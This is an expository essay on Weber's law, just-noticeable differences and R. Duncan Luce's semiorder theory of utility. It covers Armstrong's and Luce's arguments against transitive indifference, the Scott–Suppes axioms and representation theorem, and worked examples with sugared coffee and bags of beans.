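# Weber's law and just-noticeable differences in utility: Luce's semiorders and their limits

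## Weber's law, just-noticeable differences and utility

Under Weber's law, the smallest change a person notices in a stimulus, such as a weight, is a fixed fraction of its starting level. Someone holding a letter feels a coin placed on top of it, but wouldn't feel the same coin added to a suitcase. The German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found the pattern in the 1830s and 1840s by having people compare weights and the lengths of lines. Researchers have since tested it on most of the senses, in humans and in many other animals.

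Economists and philosophers describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options the person likes better. The usual theory assumes that people can tell any two different utilities apart, however close. The American mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce dropped this assumption in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), which works out what preferences look like when people can't always tell utilities apart. A person is then indifferent between two options of nearly equal utility, meaning that she has no noticeable preference for either. The theory's threshold, below which differences in utility go unnoticed, comes from laboratory work on the senses, and some of the difficulties found there also arise in Luce's theory.

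### Reading a just-noticeable difference off an experiment

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how finely a volunteer can tell weights apart. She picks a standard stimulus, say 100 g, and a set of comparison weights on either side of it. On each trial the volunteer lifts the standard and one comparison and reports which is heavier, guessing if necessary. The experimenter repeats every pairing many times, because the same person lifting the same two weights gives different answers on different trials. Then she works out, for each comparison weight, how often the volunteer judged it the heavier of the two. Invented but realistic figures might look like this:

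| Comparison weight | 94 g | 96 g | 98 g | 100 g | 102 g | 104 g | 106 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged heavier than the 100 g standard | 2% | 9% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 91% | 98% |

On a graph these shares form an S-shaped curve, the psychometric function, which gives the probability of judging one stimulus greater than another as a function of their levels. At 101 g the volunteer would be right about 63% of the time, and her accuracy climbs smoothly from there. Because the curve has no jump, researchers have to pick a point on it. The just-noticeable difference, or jnd, is the smallest change that a person reliably notices, and by convention "reliably" means on 75% of trials, halfway between pure guessing and perfect accuracy. In the table the jnd is 2 g.

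The 75% criterion is a convention with no special basis in the volunteer's experience, and a different criterion gives a different jnd. The figures above follow a formula of Gustav Fechner, the former student of Weber's who founded the experimental study of sensation. In *The Fechnerian Idea*, Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) give the probability of judging b greater than a as Φ(h(a)(b − a)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and h(a) measures the person's sensitivity at level a. The 75% point falls where b − a = 0.674/h(a). With h(100) = 0.337 per gram, that gives 2 g. For the same volunteer, a 71% criterion, which one well-known study of tones used, would give a jnd of 1.6 g, and an 85% criterion would give 3.1 g. Dzhafarov and Colonius therefore treat the jnd as a convenient summary of a distribution of responses. Some choice theorists go further and work directly with the probabilities.

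### The law and its failures

Now let the experimenter start again with a standard of 10 kg. If the volunteer obeys Weber's law, her jnd grows in step with the standard:

ΔS = kS

Here S is the baseline, the starting level against which she judges a change, ΔS is the jnd at that baseline, and k is the Weber fraction, a constant that differs between people and between kinds of stimulus. If k is 2%, for example, the jnd is 2 g on a baseline of 100 g and 200 g on a baseline of 10 kg. An extra 100 g doubles the lighter weight but is only half the jnd for the heavier one. In Fechner's formula, sensitivity h(a) is inversely proportional to a, so each doubling of the baseline makes the S-curve half as steep.

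Weber never wrote the equation. According to the psychologist Algom in *The Weber–Fechner Law*, Weber discussed the finding only briefly, near the end of his two monographs, and Fechner put it into mathematical form and named it a law.

Penconek (2025), in *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, reviews the evidence and concludes that Weber's law broadly holds for vision, hearing, pressure, smell and taste within a reasonable range of intensities. It fails most clearly at low intensities. Early experiments on the brightness of light found that the Weber fraction is higher in dim conditions, and many later studies have confirmed this. The same is true of hearing near its threshold. In *Differential Intensity Sensitivity of the Ear for Pure Tones*, twelve observers listened for changes in the intensity of tones. Their Weber fraction was higher near the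 threshold and practically constant, at between 0.05 and 0.15 depending on pitch, for tones more than a million times as intense as the faintest audible one.

A small correction takes care of much of this. Instead of a pure proportion, let

jnd = KS + C

with C a positive constant. The Weber fraction is then K + C/S, which is large when S is small and settles towards K as S grows. With K = 2% and C = 1 g, the fraction is 12% at 10 g, 3% at 100 g and barely above 2% at 10 kg. Algom traces this corrected form to Fechner and to the psychologist George Miller, whose 1947 measurements of how well listeners detect changes in the intensity of noise fit it.

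Weber's law fits pure tones less well, because their Weber fraction never quite levels off. Penconek cites a study that covered intensities from 5 to 80 decibels and described the fraction as 0.463 × (I/I₀)^(−0.072), where I₀ is the intensity at the threshold of hearing. This gives about 43% at the bottom of the range and 12% at the top. Psychologists call this the "near miss" to Weber's law, and it helps explain why experts can seem to disagree about the same evidence. Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes judge the law much less favorably than Penconek does. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, they write that it is sometimes approximately true, as for white noise well above threshold, but more often it is not. Yet over the range of the tone study, intensity rises some thirty-million-fold while the fraction falls by a factor of about three and a half. The law is false as an exact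 equation for tones, but it works remarkably well as a rough guide to how discrimination scales.

Results for other animals are similar on average but vary more. Worsley, Schroeder and Dixit (2025), in *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, pooled 40 estimates from 29 species, ranging from roundworms to mammals. They modelled the perceived difference between two stimuli as the absolute difference divided by the overall magnitude raised to some power. A power of 1 is Weber's law, and a power of 0 means that only the absolute difference counts. The average was 0.96, almost exactly Weber's law. But only 13 of the 40 estimates followed the law at all closely, eight fell short of it, ten overshot it, and in three cases the animals discriminated better at higher magnitudes. With this much variation, the average is weak support for assuming the law in a new case such as utility.

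Explanations of why Weber's law holds differ, and none is settled. Algom suggests that the cause may lie in the physical stimulus, because larger quantities fluctuate more and the observer may be registering those fluctuations. Such fluctuations don't always lead to Weber's law, however. In a beam of light, the variance of the photon count grows in proportion to its mean, so if the jnd follows the standard deviation, it will grow only with the square root of intensity. Penconek instead considers how the brain makes choices. He simulated a network in which two pools of neurons compete to settle a comparison, and found roughly constant Weber fractions near the threshold, although the model did not reproduce the full size of the law's failures at low intensity. If the law comes from how brains compare things, it might extend to comparisons of value, though that is a conjecture. There is little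 reason to expect it in preferences if it comes from physical fluctuations.

### Two logarithms

Weber's law concerns stimuli. In 1860 Fechner proposed a scale for the sensations themselves. In the textbook version of his argument, every jnd adds the same amount to the sensation. With k = 2%, it takes 35 just-noticeable steps to get from 100 g to 200 g, and another 35 to get from 200 g to 400 g. Equal ratios of weight therefore produce equal steps of felt heaviness, and sensation grows as the logarithm of the stimulus: ψ = m ln(S/S₀), where S₀ is the faintest detectable stimulus and m is a constant. Weber's law does not imply that all jnds feel equally large. The Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman kept Weber's law but supposed that the felt jnd grows in proportion to the sensation, which gives a power function. Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that Fechner did not rely on jnds at all. On their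 reading, he started by assuming that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio and that felt differences add up along a scale. The logarithm is the only well-behaved function that satisfies both conditions.

More than a century earlier, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had derived a logarithmic utility function for money. His *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954) is the English translation of a Latin paper from 1738. He assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, so that du = b dw/w, which integrates to u = b ln(w/w₀). If one man has 100,000 ducats and another has 100,000 half-ducats, a gain of one ducat is worth twice as much to the second. Bernoulli also used the function to value gambles. A player who owns 100 ducats and stakes 50 on an even bet holds a position worth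 √(50 × 150), or a little under 87 ducats, so even a fair bet leaves him worse off. The theory has no threshold, because Bernoulli supposed that any increase in wealth, "no matter how insignificant", adds some utility.

### What economists mean by utility

Bernoulli treated utility as a magnitude, but by the early twentieth century many economists doubted that it was one. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* attributes to Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" the view that people's choices are the only secure foundation for judgements about utility, and ordinary choices reveal only an order. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Utility theory*, a function u represents a person's preferences if u(x) is at least as great as u(y) exactly when she likes x at least as well as y. Many functions meet this condition. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, her preferences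 can be represented by assigning them 3, 2 and 1, or equally by 100, 2 and 1.

This is ordinal utility, a numerical scale on which only the order of the numbers has meaning. That is a problem for the idea of a jnd in utility. The gap between tea and coffee is 1 on the first scale and 98 on the second, and since both scales are equally correct, there is no fact about whether the gap is small.

In their 1944 book on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more information about utility from people's choices by letting them choose between gambles. For example, tea might be assigned a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. If a drinker is indifferent between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives tea with probability 0.7 and water otherwise, coffee has a utility of 0.7. Provided her preferences over gambles meet certain consistency conditions, she ranks every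 lottery by its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its prizes weighted by their probabilities. Choices between gambles determine this scale, called lottery utility, completely except for its zero and unit. Luce and Suppes put temperature in the same class of scale, because a thermometer's zero and the size of its degree are also matters of choice.

As with temperature, changing the zero and unit of lottery utility preserves ratios of differences but not ratios of levels. If the drinks are rescaled so that water is 40 and tea is 100, coffee becomes 82. The gap between tea and coffee is still three-sevenths of the gap between coffee and water, but coffee now has 82% of the utility of tea instead of 70%. A 2% rise in utility therefore has no definite meaning without a reason to put the zero in a particular place. Weber's law needs such a reason because it is a claim about percentages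 of a level. Many economists have been wary of reading even differences into utility. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe a reluctance to admit "cardinal" utility functions, those that represent more than order, which has persisted since von Neumann and Morgenstern's work.

Ordinal and lottery utility both start from a weak order, a ranking with ties in which preference and indifference are both transitive. Transitive indifference means that if a person is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, then she is indifferent between x and z. This holds in these theories because indifferent options have equal utility. With a positive jnd, indifference is no longer transitive. The volunteer with a jnd of 2 g cannot reliably tell 100 g from 101 g, or 101 g from 102 g, but she can tell 100 g from 102 g. On the view taken in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, the standard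 model of choice is therefore an idealization that sets the jnd to zero.

### Noticing a quantity and noticing a utility

Luce argued against transitive indifference with cups of coffee that differ by tiny amounts of sugar. His example leaves open whether the drinker cannot taste the extra sugar, or can taste it but notices no difference in how much she wants the cup. Weber's law, as psychologists have tested it, covers only the first case, where the limit is on noticing a change in a quantity rather than a change in utility. Algom stresses that both the baseline and the just-noticeable difference in the law are physical amounts, measured in grams or units of light, and that the law does not describe how large the change feels.

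With money, the limit on telling two amounts apart is completely different from the limit on noticing the difference they make to one's life. Algom points out that Weber's law does not apply to written numbers, since any child can tell 3 from 4; if numerals had a Weber fraction of 8%, the first larger number a person could tell apart from 200 would be 216. Someone comparing a salary of 50,000 with one of 50,010 sees at once which is larger, but her ability to read the figures does not determine whether the extra ten would make a noticeable difference to her.

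When a person has a threshold for noticing changes in a quantity, the corresponding threshold in utility depends on the utility function. Under Weber's law, the smallest noticeable addition to a baseline S is kS, which changes utility by u(S + kS) − u(S). If utility is logarithmic, u = b ln S, this change is b ln(1 + k) at every baseline, so the utility threshold is constant. If utility is proportional to the quantity, a 2% Weber fraction gives a utility threshold 100 times as large at 10 kg as at 100 g.

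## Luce's argument that indifference is not transitive

The English economist Wallace Edwin Armstrong had been arguing against transitive indifference for seventeen years before Luce did so in 1956. Armstrong studied psychology in his last year as a Cambridge undergraduate, researched the money system of Rossel Island, off New Guinea, and taught anthropology before he published his first article on choice in 1939. Aggio (2025), in *Um desenvolvimento desviante na teoria da escolha*, traces his objection to what Cambridge students of the time learned about the limits of perception.

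### Armstrong's bread and cheese

Armstrong was attacking the version of ordinal utility that John Hicks and Roy Allen gave in 1934. In that theory, a consumer divides her options into those she rejects and those she likes best. She is indifferent between any two of the best ones, which all have the same utility. Armstrong accepted the division but not the claim about the best options. Suppose the consumer has some bread and some cheese, and swaps a sliver of cheese for a sliver of bread, too little to make her prefer either combination. She can repeat such swaps, indifferent each time between what she had and what she gets, until she reaches a combination that she clearly likes more, or less, than the first. In 1950 Armstrong wrote that the only explanation that seemed to work was the "imperfect powers of discrimination of the human mind".

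Armstrong's remedy was to pair a utility function with a minimum difference. A person prefers one option to another only when its utility is greater by at least that minimum, and is otherwise indifferent. This is already Luce's model in outline, although Armstrong never worked out which patterns of preference it permits.

Others had come close to the same idea. The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote of a "just perceivable increment" in 1881, and Pareto compared human perception to a balance too coarse to register small differences in weight. In a 1936 article, the Romanian economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen connected intransitive indifference with a psychological threshold. Armstrong later admitted that he hadn't known of that article when he wrote his own.

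In 1956 Hicks described Armstrong's proposals as qualifications of the usual theory of preference rather than a rejection of it. A year later the Indian economist Tapas Majumdar tried to reconcile the two sides by separating two meanings of indifference. On his reading, Hicks and Allen meant exact compensation, in which some amount of extra bread precisely makes up for the loss of some cheese. Indifference in this sense is automatically transitive, however different the options are. Armstrong meant that two options are too close to tell apart. Armstrong replied that even if a set of exactly compensating combinations exists, others lie so near to it that the consumer can't tell which ones belong. This seems right, and it means that exact compensation keeps indifference transitive by making it something the consumer can't recognize.

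In 1954 the psychologist Ward Edwards made a more damaging criticism, writing that Armstrong had failed to understand that the jnd is a statistical concept. On an S-shaped psychometric curve, even the smallest difference has some effect. A consumer who would swear that a sliver of bread makes no difference might still choose one combination over the other 51% of the time. If indifference means choosing each option exactly half the time, she is not indifferent even at the first swap in Armstrong's chain. Aggio agrees with Edwards that Armstrong implicitly treated the jnd as a sharp cutoff.

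### Four hundred and one cups

Luce developed the semiorder during a 1954–55 fellowship at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford. He had trained as a mathematician, and by his own account he was fascinated there by both von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and the work of Weber and Fechner. He quoted Armstrong's remark about imperfect discrimination and recalled what psychologists had found about comparing weights. Because a theory of preference needs an example about preference, he then used one about coffee.

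The subject of Luce's example likes his coffee better with one cube of sugar than with five, and Luce thought that such a person should not be difficult to find. An experimenter makes him 401 cups, numbered from i = 0 to i = 400, so that cup i contains

(1 + i/100)x grams of sugar,

where x is the weight of one cube. Cup 0 then has one cube's worth of sugar, cup 100 has two and cup 400 has five. Each cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, which is 40 milligrams if a cube weighs 4 g. Luce took it to be evident that the subject would be indifferent between any cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent between cup 0 and cup 400, and the experimenter picked him because he isn't.

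If indifference is transitive, a subject who prefers cup 0 to cup 400 must also have a preference between at least one pair of neighbouring cups, perhaps 212 and 213. If a defender of transitivity insists that such a pair exists, the experimenter can prepare the series again with a thousandth of a cube between neighbours, and then a ten-thousandth. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, compares the example to the sorites, the puzzle of how a heap of sand can stop being a heap when removing one grain never seems to make the difference. Luce's problem was easier to solve than the sorites, because he could give up the transitivity of indifference and keep everything else.

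Luce's coffee example is a thought experiment, so his premise that the subject is indifferent between neighbouring cups rests on its plausibility. But the premise requires very little, since it doesn't specify how large the threshold is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Weber's law holds and the subject's Weber fraction for sugar in coffee is 10%, so that he notices an increase only if it exceeds a tenth of the sugar already there. Cup 1 has 1% more sugar than cup 0, and cup 400 has only 0.2% more than cup 399. The difference between neighbours is therefore a tenth of his threshold at the start of the series and about a fiftieth at the end.

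The first cup that he can tell apart from cup 0 is cup 11, because cup 10 has exactly 10% more sugar and so falls just short. Further along the series he needs a larger gap:

| Starting cup | Sugar in cubes | First sweeter cup he can tell apart | Sugar in cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 11 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 121 | 2.21 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 231 | 3.31 |
| 300 | 4.00 | 341 | 4.41 |

The series covers about 16 full jnds, since multiplying one cube by 1.1 sixteen times gives 4.59 cubes and a seventeenth time gives 5.05. Three cups are enough to show that indifference is not transitive. The subject can't tell cup 0 from cup 8, which has 8% more sugar, or cup 8 from cup 16, which has 7.4% more than cup 8. But cup 16 has 16% more sugar than cup 0, and he can taste that difference. If he likes his coffee less sweet, he prefers cup 0 to cup 16 but is indifferent between each of them and cup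 8.

Later authors often retell the story with single grains of sugar. In Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, the drinker starts with unsweetened coffee and adds one grain at a time. The smaller steps make indifference between neighbouring cups even harder to deny. But under Weber's law the smallest noticeable increase is proportional to the sugar already in the cup. For unsweetened coffee that increase is zero, so the law taken literally implies that the drinker notices the first grain. Luce's series avoids this problem because it begins with a whole cube.

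Luce added what he called a "basic philosophic objection" to transitive indifference, based on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely certain pairs of physical quantities can both be fixed. This is the weakest part of his case. Quantum limits are far too small to affect anyone's taste in coffee, and it isn't clear that they apply to preferences at all. Pareto's balance illustrates the useful point more simply, since the "no difference" readings of any instrument with limited precision, even a kitchen scale, are not transitive either.

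### What a semiorder rules out

A person who can't distinguish nearby utilities still has orderly preferences, and Luce introduced semiorders to try to describe that order without mentioning utility. If he had only dropped transitive indifference, his theory would have had little content, because a person's indifferences could then form almost any pattern.

The usual definition comes from a 1958 article by the logician Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes. Write w ≻ x when a person noticeably prefers w to x, and call her indifferent between two options when neither w ≻ x nor x ≻ w. Her preferences form a semiorder if they satisfy three conditions for all options w, x, y and z:

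1. Never x ≻ x.
2. If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
3. If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

Condition 1, irreflexivity, means that nobody prefers an option to itself. Condition 2 requires that if A is preferred to B and C is preferred to D, then A is preferred to D or C is preferred to B. Condition 3 requires that if A is preferred to B and B is preferred to C, then any fourth option is noticeably worse than A or noticeably better than C.

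A diagram can show what these conditions forbid, with a dot for each option and an arrow from each option to every option it beats. Condition 1 forbids an arrow from a dot to itself. Condition 2 forbids having one arrow from w to x and another from y to z when no arrow connects the two pairs. Condition 3 forbids a chain of arrows from w to x to y when no arrow connects a fourth dot, z, to any of the three.

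Both forbidden four-dot pictures are easy to imagine in real life. Suppose someone prefers weak coffee to strong coffee and weak tea to strong tea, but has no preference between any cup of coffee and any cup of tea. Her preferences make two separate arrows, which condition 2 forbids. Or suppose she ranks three coffees but has no preference between any of them and a glass of an unfamiliar juice. The juice is then the lone dot that condition 3 forbids. Neither person seems confused. A semiorder describes someone who judges all of her options on one scale with the same limited precision, not someone who finds it hard to compare different kinds of thing. The intransitive indifference in the coffee series comes only from limited precision on one scale.

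Let u be any utility function and δ any positive number. If x ≻ y exactly when u(x) − u(y) > δ, then ≻ satisfies the three conditions.

For condition 1, u(x) − u(x) is zero, which is not greater than δ.

For condition 2, suppose that w ≻ x and y ≻ z. Then u(w) − u(x) > δ and u(y) − u(z) > δ, and adding these gives

u(w) + u(y) − u(x) − u(z) > 2δ.

Now suppose that neither w ≻ z nor y ≻ x. Then u(w) − u(z) ≤ δ and u(y) − u(x) ≤ δ. Adding these inequalities gives the same left-hand side as before, but now it is at most 2δ, which is a contradiction.

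For condition 3, suppose w ≻ x and x ≻ y, so u(w) − u(y) > 2δ. If neither w ≻ z nor z ≻ y, then u(w) − u(z) ≤ δ and u(z) − u(y) ≤ δ. Adding these gives u(w) − u(y) ≤ 2δ, again a contradiction.

Scott and Suppes proved the converse for finite sets of options. If someone's preferences satisfy the three conditions, some utility function and fixed margin will reproduce those preferences.

Luce's own version had four axioms and used P for preference and I for indifference. The first two say that exactly one of aPb, bPa and aIb holds for any two options, and that every option is indifferent to itself. The third says that if aPb, bIc and cPd, then aPd. The fourth says that if aPb and bPc, no option d can be indifferent to all of a, b and c. Luce illustrated the last two with long arrows for preferences and short lines for indifferences, which reflects the idea behind the whole theory that any noticeable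 difference is larger than any unnoticeable one. In the third axiom, the step from b to c may run back towards the better options, but it is too short to cancel either of the preferences around it. In the fourth, two unnoticeable differences can't add up to two noticeable ones. Given the first two axioms, the last two rule out the same patterns as conditions 2 and 3.

### Why preference stays transitive

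Indifference is not transitive because differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Preference is still transitive, because if u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than δ, and u(y) exceeds u(z) by more than δ, then u(x) exceeds u(z) by more than 2δ. The coffee drinker who prefers cup 0 to cup 11, and cup 11 to cup 23, must therefore prefer cup 0 to cup 23.

The same result follows from the axioms without using utility. Take condition 2 and let y = x. If w ≻ x and x ≻ z, then w ≻ z or x ≻ x. Condition 1 rules out x ≻ x, so w ≻ z.

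Luce knew of experiments in which people's strict preferences had not been transitive, but he thought rationality requires them to be. He quoted the statistician Leonard Savage, who said that finding a cycle in his own preferences would affect him in the same way as finding that some of his beliefs contradicted each other. Philosophers often add the money pump, in which a person with cyclic preferences pays for one trade after another and ends up with what she started with and less money. Luce therefore kept the transitivity of strict preference, which he took to be a requirement of reason, and gave up only the transitivity of indifference, which he thought rested on a mistaken assumption about how finely people can discriminate.

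### What Luce took from Weber

Argenziano and Gilboa (2017), in *Psychophysical foundations of the Cobb–Douglas utility function*, state Weber's law as a constant ratio and then write that Luce "used this observation" to refine the theory of consumer choice. This overstates how much Luce took from Weber. Their 2018 paper is more accurate, since it attributes to Luce only the observation that people fail to notice small changes.

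Luce's argument against transitive indifference uses the idea of a threshold but does not depend on Weber's law. In his abstract, Luce describes his axioms as substantially equivalent to a theory of utility with "just noticeable difference functions", which give the just-noticeable change for any value of utility. The abstract does not require this change to be a constant fraction of the utility, or even to grow with it, so Weber's law would be one special case among many. Suppose the coffee drinker notices any increase of more than a tenth of a cube, however sweet the coffee already is. His jnd is then the same at five cubes as at one, which violates Weber's law, and the series contains 40 jnds instead of about 16. He is still indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, and still prefers cup 0 to cup 400.

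Luce also changed the kind of threshold, writing that his theory gives a "non-statistical analogue" of the jnd in psychophysics. This is a fair answer to Edwards as far as it goes, because Luce admits a simplification that Armstrong had made without comment. The coffee series shows how large the simplification is. If the subject notices a 10% increase on 75% of trials and always takes the cup that seems less sweet, then on Fechner's formula he chooses cup 0 over cup 1 about 53% of the time, over cup 10 exactly 75% of the time and over cup 11 about 77% of the time. In the semiorder he is indifferent between cups 0 and 10 but prefers cup 0 to cup 11, although the two choice probabilities differ by only about two percentage points. Looking back in 1989, Luce suggested that algebraic models of this kind are best seen as describing the central tendency of a probabilistic process. On that view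 the semiorder is useful for working out what a threshold implies, but it would be a mistake to look for the exact cup at which a preference begins.

### From a fixed ratio to a fixed margin

Weber's law and the semiorder do fit together, and the link between them is the logarithm. Under Weber's law a person can tell a larger quantity T from S when T is more than (1 + k) times S, or, in logarithms, when

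ln T − ln S > ln(1 + k).

She therefore behaves as if she compared the logarithms of quantities with a fixed margin, δ = ln(1 + k). This rule has the form of a semiorder, with the logarithm in place of utility. For the coffee drinker with k = 10%, the margin is 0.0953. Cup 10 is exactly one margin from cup 0, and cup 11, at ln 1.11 = 0.1044, is beyond it. The whole series spans ln 5 = 1.609, or 16.9 margins.

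A person's choices can form a semiorder without following Weber's law. Someone with a constant threshold of a tenth of a cube, for example, has a semiorder whose scale is the amount of sugar itself. If a person's choices satisfy all three semiorder conditions, a researcher can conclude that one scale with one margin fits them, but not that the scale is logarithmic. To test Weber's law, she would also have to measure how the threshold changes with the amount of sugar.

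The logarithm in this argument measures sugar, and it measures utility only if we also assume something about what the drinker likes. If he always prefers less sugar, we can set u = −ln S, and the 16 jnds of sugar between one cube and five are also 16 jnds of utility. But Luce's argument only requires that he prefer one cube to five. He might like two cubes best, and dislike any other amount in proportion to its distance from two on the logarithmic scale. He would then like one cube and four cubes equally, although he can easily taste the difference. With the same margin of 0.0953, one cube is better than five by only 2.3 jnds of utility. His preferences still form a semiorder, and the series still leads from a cup he prefers to one he likes less by steps he doesn't notice. We can therefore infer very little about how strongly he prefers the first cup to the last from the number of tastes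 he can tell apart between them.

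## How a semiorder is turned into a utility scale with a threshold

If a person compares utilities with a fixed margin, her preferences always form a semiorder. A researcher has to reason in the other direction, because she observes the preferences and has to find the utilities. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, proved that this is always possible when the set of options is finite. A preference relation on such a set is a semiorder exactly when it has a threshold representation (u, δ), which consists of a utility function u and a positive margin δ such that

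x ≻ y exactly when u(x) − u(y) > δ.

The size of δ is arbitrary, because multiplying δ and every utility by the same positive number leaves all the comparisons unchanged. Scott and Suppes therefore set δ = 1, which makes the jnd the unit of utility.

*Basic Measurement Theory* reduces the study of measurement to two problems, justifying the use of numbers for a set of objects and determining how far those numbers are unique. The theorem justifies the numbers, but they are unique only in a limited sense, which matters for anyone who wants to treat jnds as amounts of utility.

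### Five bags of coffee beans

Suppose a woman who always wants more coffee compares five bags of beans by hand. They weigh 100, 106, 112, 120 and 135 g. She obeys Weber's law with k = 10%, so she prefers the heavier of two bags if it is more than 10% heavier, and is otherwise indifferent.

| Bag | Weight she must exceed to notice | Bags she prefers to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 g | 110 g | 112 g, 120 g, 135 g |
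| 106 g | 116.6 g | 120 g, 135 g |
| 112 g | 123.2 g | 135 g |
| 120 g | 132 g | 135 g |
| 135 g | 148.5 g | none |

She is indifferent between 100 and 106, between 106 and 112, and between 112 and 120, and has a preference in the other seven of the ten pairs.

A researcher who knows these ten answers but not the weights can still put the bags in order, even where the woman noticed no difference. The woman prefers the 112 g bag to the 100 g bag but not to the 106 g bag, which is evidence that the 106 g bag is better than the 100 g bag. This is indirect ranking, which uses a third option to separate two that the person can't tell apart. Scott and Suppes rank x at least as high as y when she prefers every option to y that she prefers to x, and she prefers x to every option that she prefers y to. They show that this ranking is always a weak order in a semiorder. Options that tie in it are perfect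 substitutes and can share a number. A sixth bag of 121 g would tie with the 120 g bag, because the woman's answers about the other four bags would be the same for both.

With δ = 1, and with utility rising along the indirect ranking, the ten answers reduce to six inequalities:

- u(112) − u(100) > 1
- u(120) − u(106) > 1
- u(135) − u(120) > 1
- u(106) − u(100) ≤ 1
- u(112) − u(106) ≤ 1
- u(120) − u(112) ≤ 1

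The other four preferences follow from these. For example, since u(135) exceeds u(120) by more than 1, it exceeds u(112) by even more.

The researcher can solve the inequalities from the bottom up. She puts the 100 g bag at 0. The 106 g bag must be above 0 and no higher than 1, and she picks 0.5. The 112 g bag must be above 1, since the woman prefers it to the 100 g bag, and no higher than 1.5, since she doesn't prefer it to the 106 g bag. The researcher picks 1.2. The 120 g bag must be above 1.5 and no higher than 2.2, and she picks 1.7. The 135 g bag must be above 2.7, and she picks 2.8.

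Scott and Suppes build their scale in much the same way, but use a formula to choose a point inside each window. The window is never empty if each value stays strictly below its upper limit.

A researcher who knew the weights could use a logarithmic scale instead. The utility of a bag weighing S grams, counted in jnds from 100 g, is then ln(S/100)/ln 1.1, which gives 0, 0.61, 1.19, 1.91 and 3.15. These values satisfy the same six inequalities, so both scales represent the same preferences.

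### Why the inequalities never contradict each other

Five bags are easy to place on the scale by hand, but the theorem covers every finite semiorder. Suzuki notes that Scott later simplified the proof by asking when a finite system of linear inequalities has a solution. The idea is easiest to follow by moving from one option to the next.

If the person prefers x to y, moving from y to x raises utility by more than 1 unit. We call this a step up. If she does not prefer x to y, then u(y) ≥ u(x) − 1, so moving from x to y lowers utility by at most 1 unit. We call this a step down, although utility may rise. The total change over a walk that returns to its starting point must be zero. If the walk has at least one step up, and at least as many steps up as steps down, the inequalities make the total change positive, which is a contradiction. A finite system of this kind has a solution unless such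 a walk exists.

Suppose a drinker prefers weak coffee to strong coffee and weak tea to strong tea, but has no preference between any coffee and any tea. No utility function with a fixed threshold fits her preferences. If the threshold is 1 unit, the changes from strong coffee to weak coffee and from strong tea to weak tea gain more than 2 units in total, while the changes from weak coffee to strong tea and from weak tea to strong coffee lose at most 2. Together these four changes lead back to the starting drink, so the gains and losses would have to be equal.

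In a semiorder, any contradictory walk could be shortened until it became impossible. Suppose the walk goes up from a to b, down to c and up to d. Then b ≻ a and d ≻ c, but not b ≻ c. By condition 2, b ≻ c or d ≻ a, so d ≻ a, and a single step up from a to d can replace all three steps. Now suppose the walk goes up from a to b, up to c and down to d. By condition 3, c ≻ d or d ≻ a. Since c ≻ d is false, a single step up from a to d can again replace all three. Each replacement removes one step up and one step down, so the walk remains contradictory. Repeating this leaves either one step up and one step down between the same two options, or only steps up. In the first case, the person both prefers x to y and does not. In the second, the steps lead back to the start, so by transitivity she prefers some option to itself, which condition 1 forbids. A semiorder therefore has no contradictory walk,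 and the inequalities have a solution.

The theory is easy to test because no condition mentions more than four options. As Scott and Suppes point out, a researcher only has to check the options four at a time. By contrast, they proved that no check on a limited number of options at a time is enough when people compare differences, such as whether two sounds differ more in loudness than two others do. In one of their examples, a numerical scale fits any nine of ten items but not all ten.

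### How much of the scale is arbitrary

The hand-built scale and the logarithmic scale represent the same preferences but put different distances between the bags. A third scale can be made from the logarithmic one by keeping the whole-number part of each value and squaring the fractional part, so that 0.61 becomes 0.37 and 1.91 becomes 1.83.

| Scale | 100 g | 106 g | 112 g | 120 g | 135 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
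| Hand-built | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 0.61 | 1.19 | 1.91 | 3.15 |
| Bent | 0 | 0.37 | 1.04 | 1.83 | 3.02 |

On the logarithmic scale, the step from 100 to 106 g is slightly larger than the step from 106 to 112 g, but on the other scales it is smaller. The woman's preferences can't show which ordering is right, because both steps are below her threshold.

With enough options, larger utility differences are determined more precisely. With only these five bags, the 135 g bag could have a utility of 50, because the woman prefers it to every other bag and nothing limits how far above them it lies. If we add bags of 111 g and 122.5 g, she notices each step from 100 to 111, 122.5 and 135 g. The 135 g bag must then be more than 3 units above the 100 g bag, which rules out the hand-built scale. If we also add bags of 110, 121 and 133.1 g, she notices none of the four steps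 from 100 to 110, 121, 133.1 and 135 g, so the total can't be more than 4 units. Any scale that covers all weights must therefore put 135 g between 3 and 4 jnds above 100 g, but the exact position in that range is a free choice.

Argenziano and Gilboa state that a researcher may replace u with any increasing function of u that leaves the number of δ-steps between options unchanged. Within a single step she can assign any increasing values, as long as the whole step still measures δ. They conclude that the number of steps can measure how intense a preference is, and can give empirical meaning to claims such as that money has decreasing marginal utility. The number of steps does contain more information than ordinal utility, but it measures intensity only if we also assume that every jnd is worth the same, which the theorem doesn't establish.

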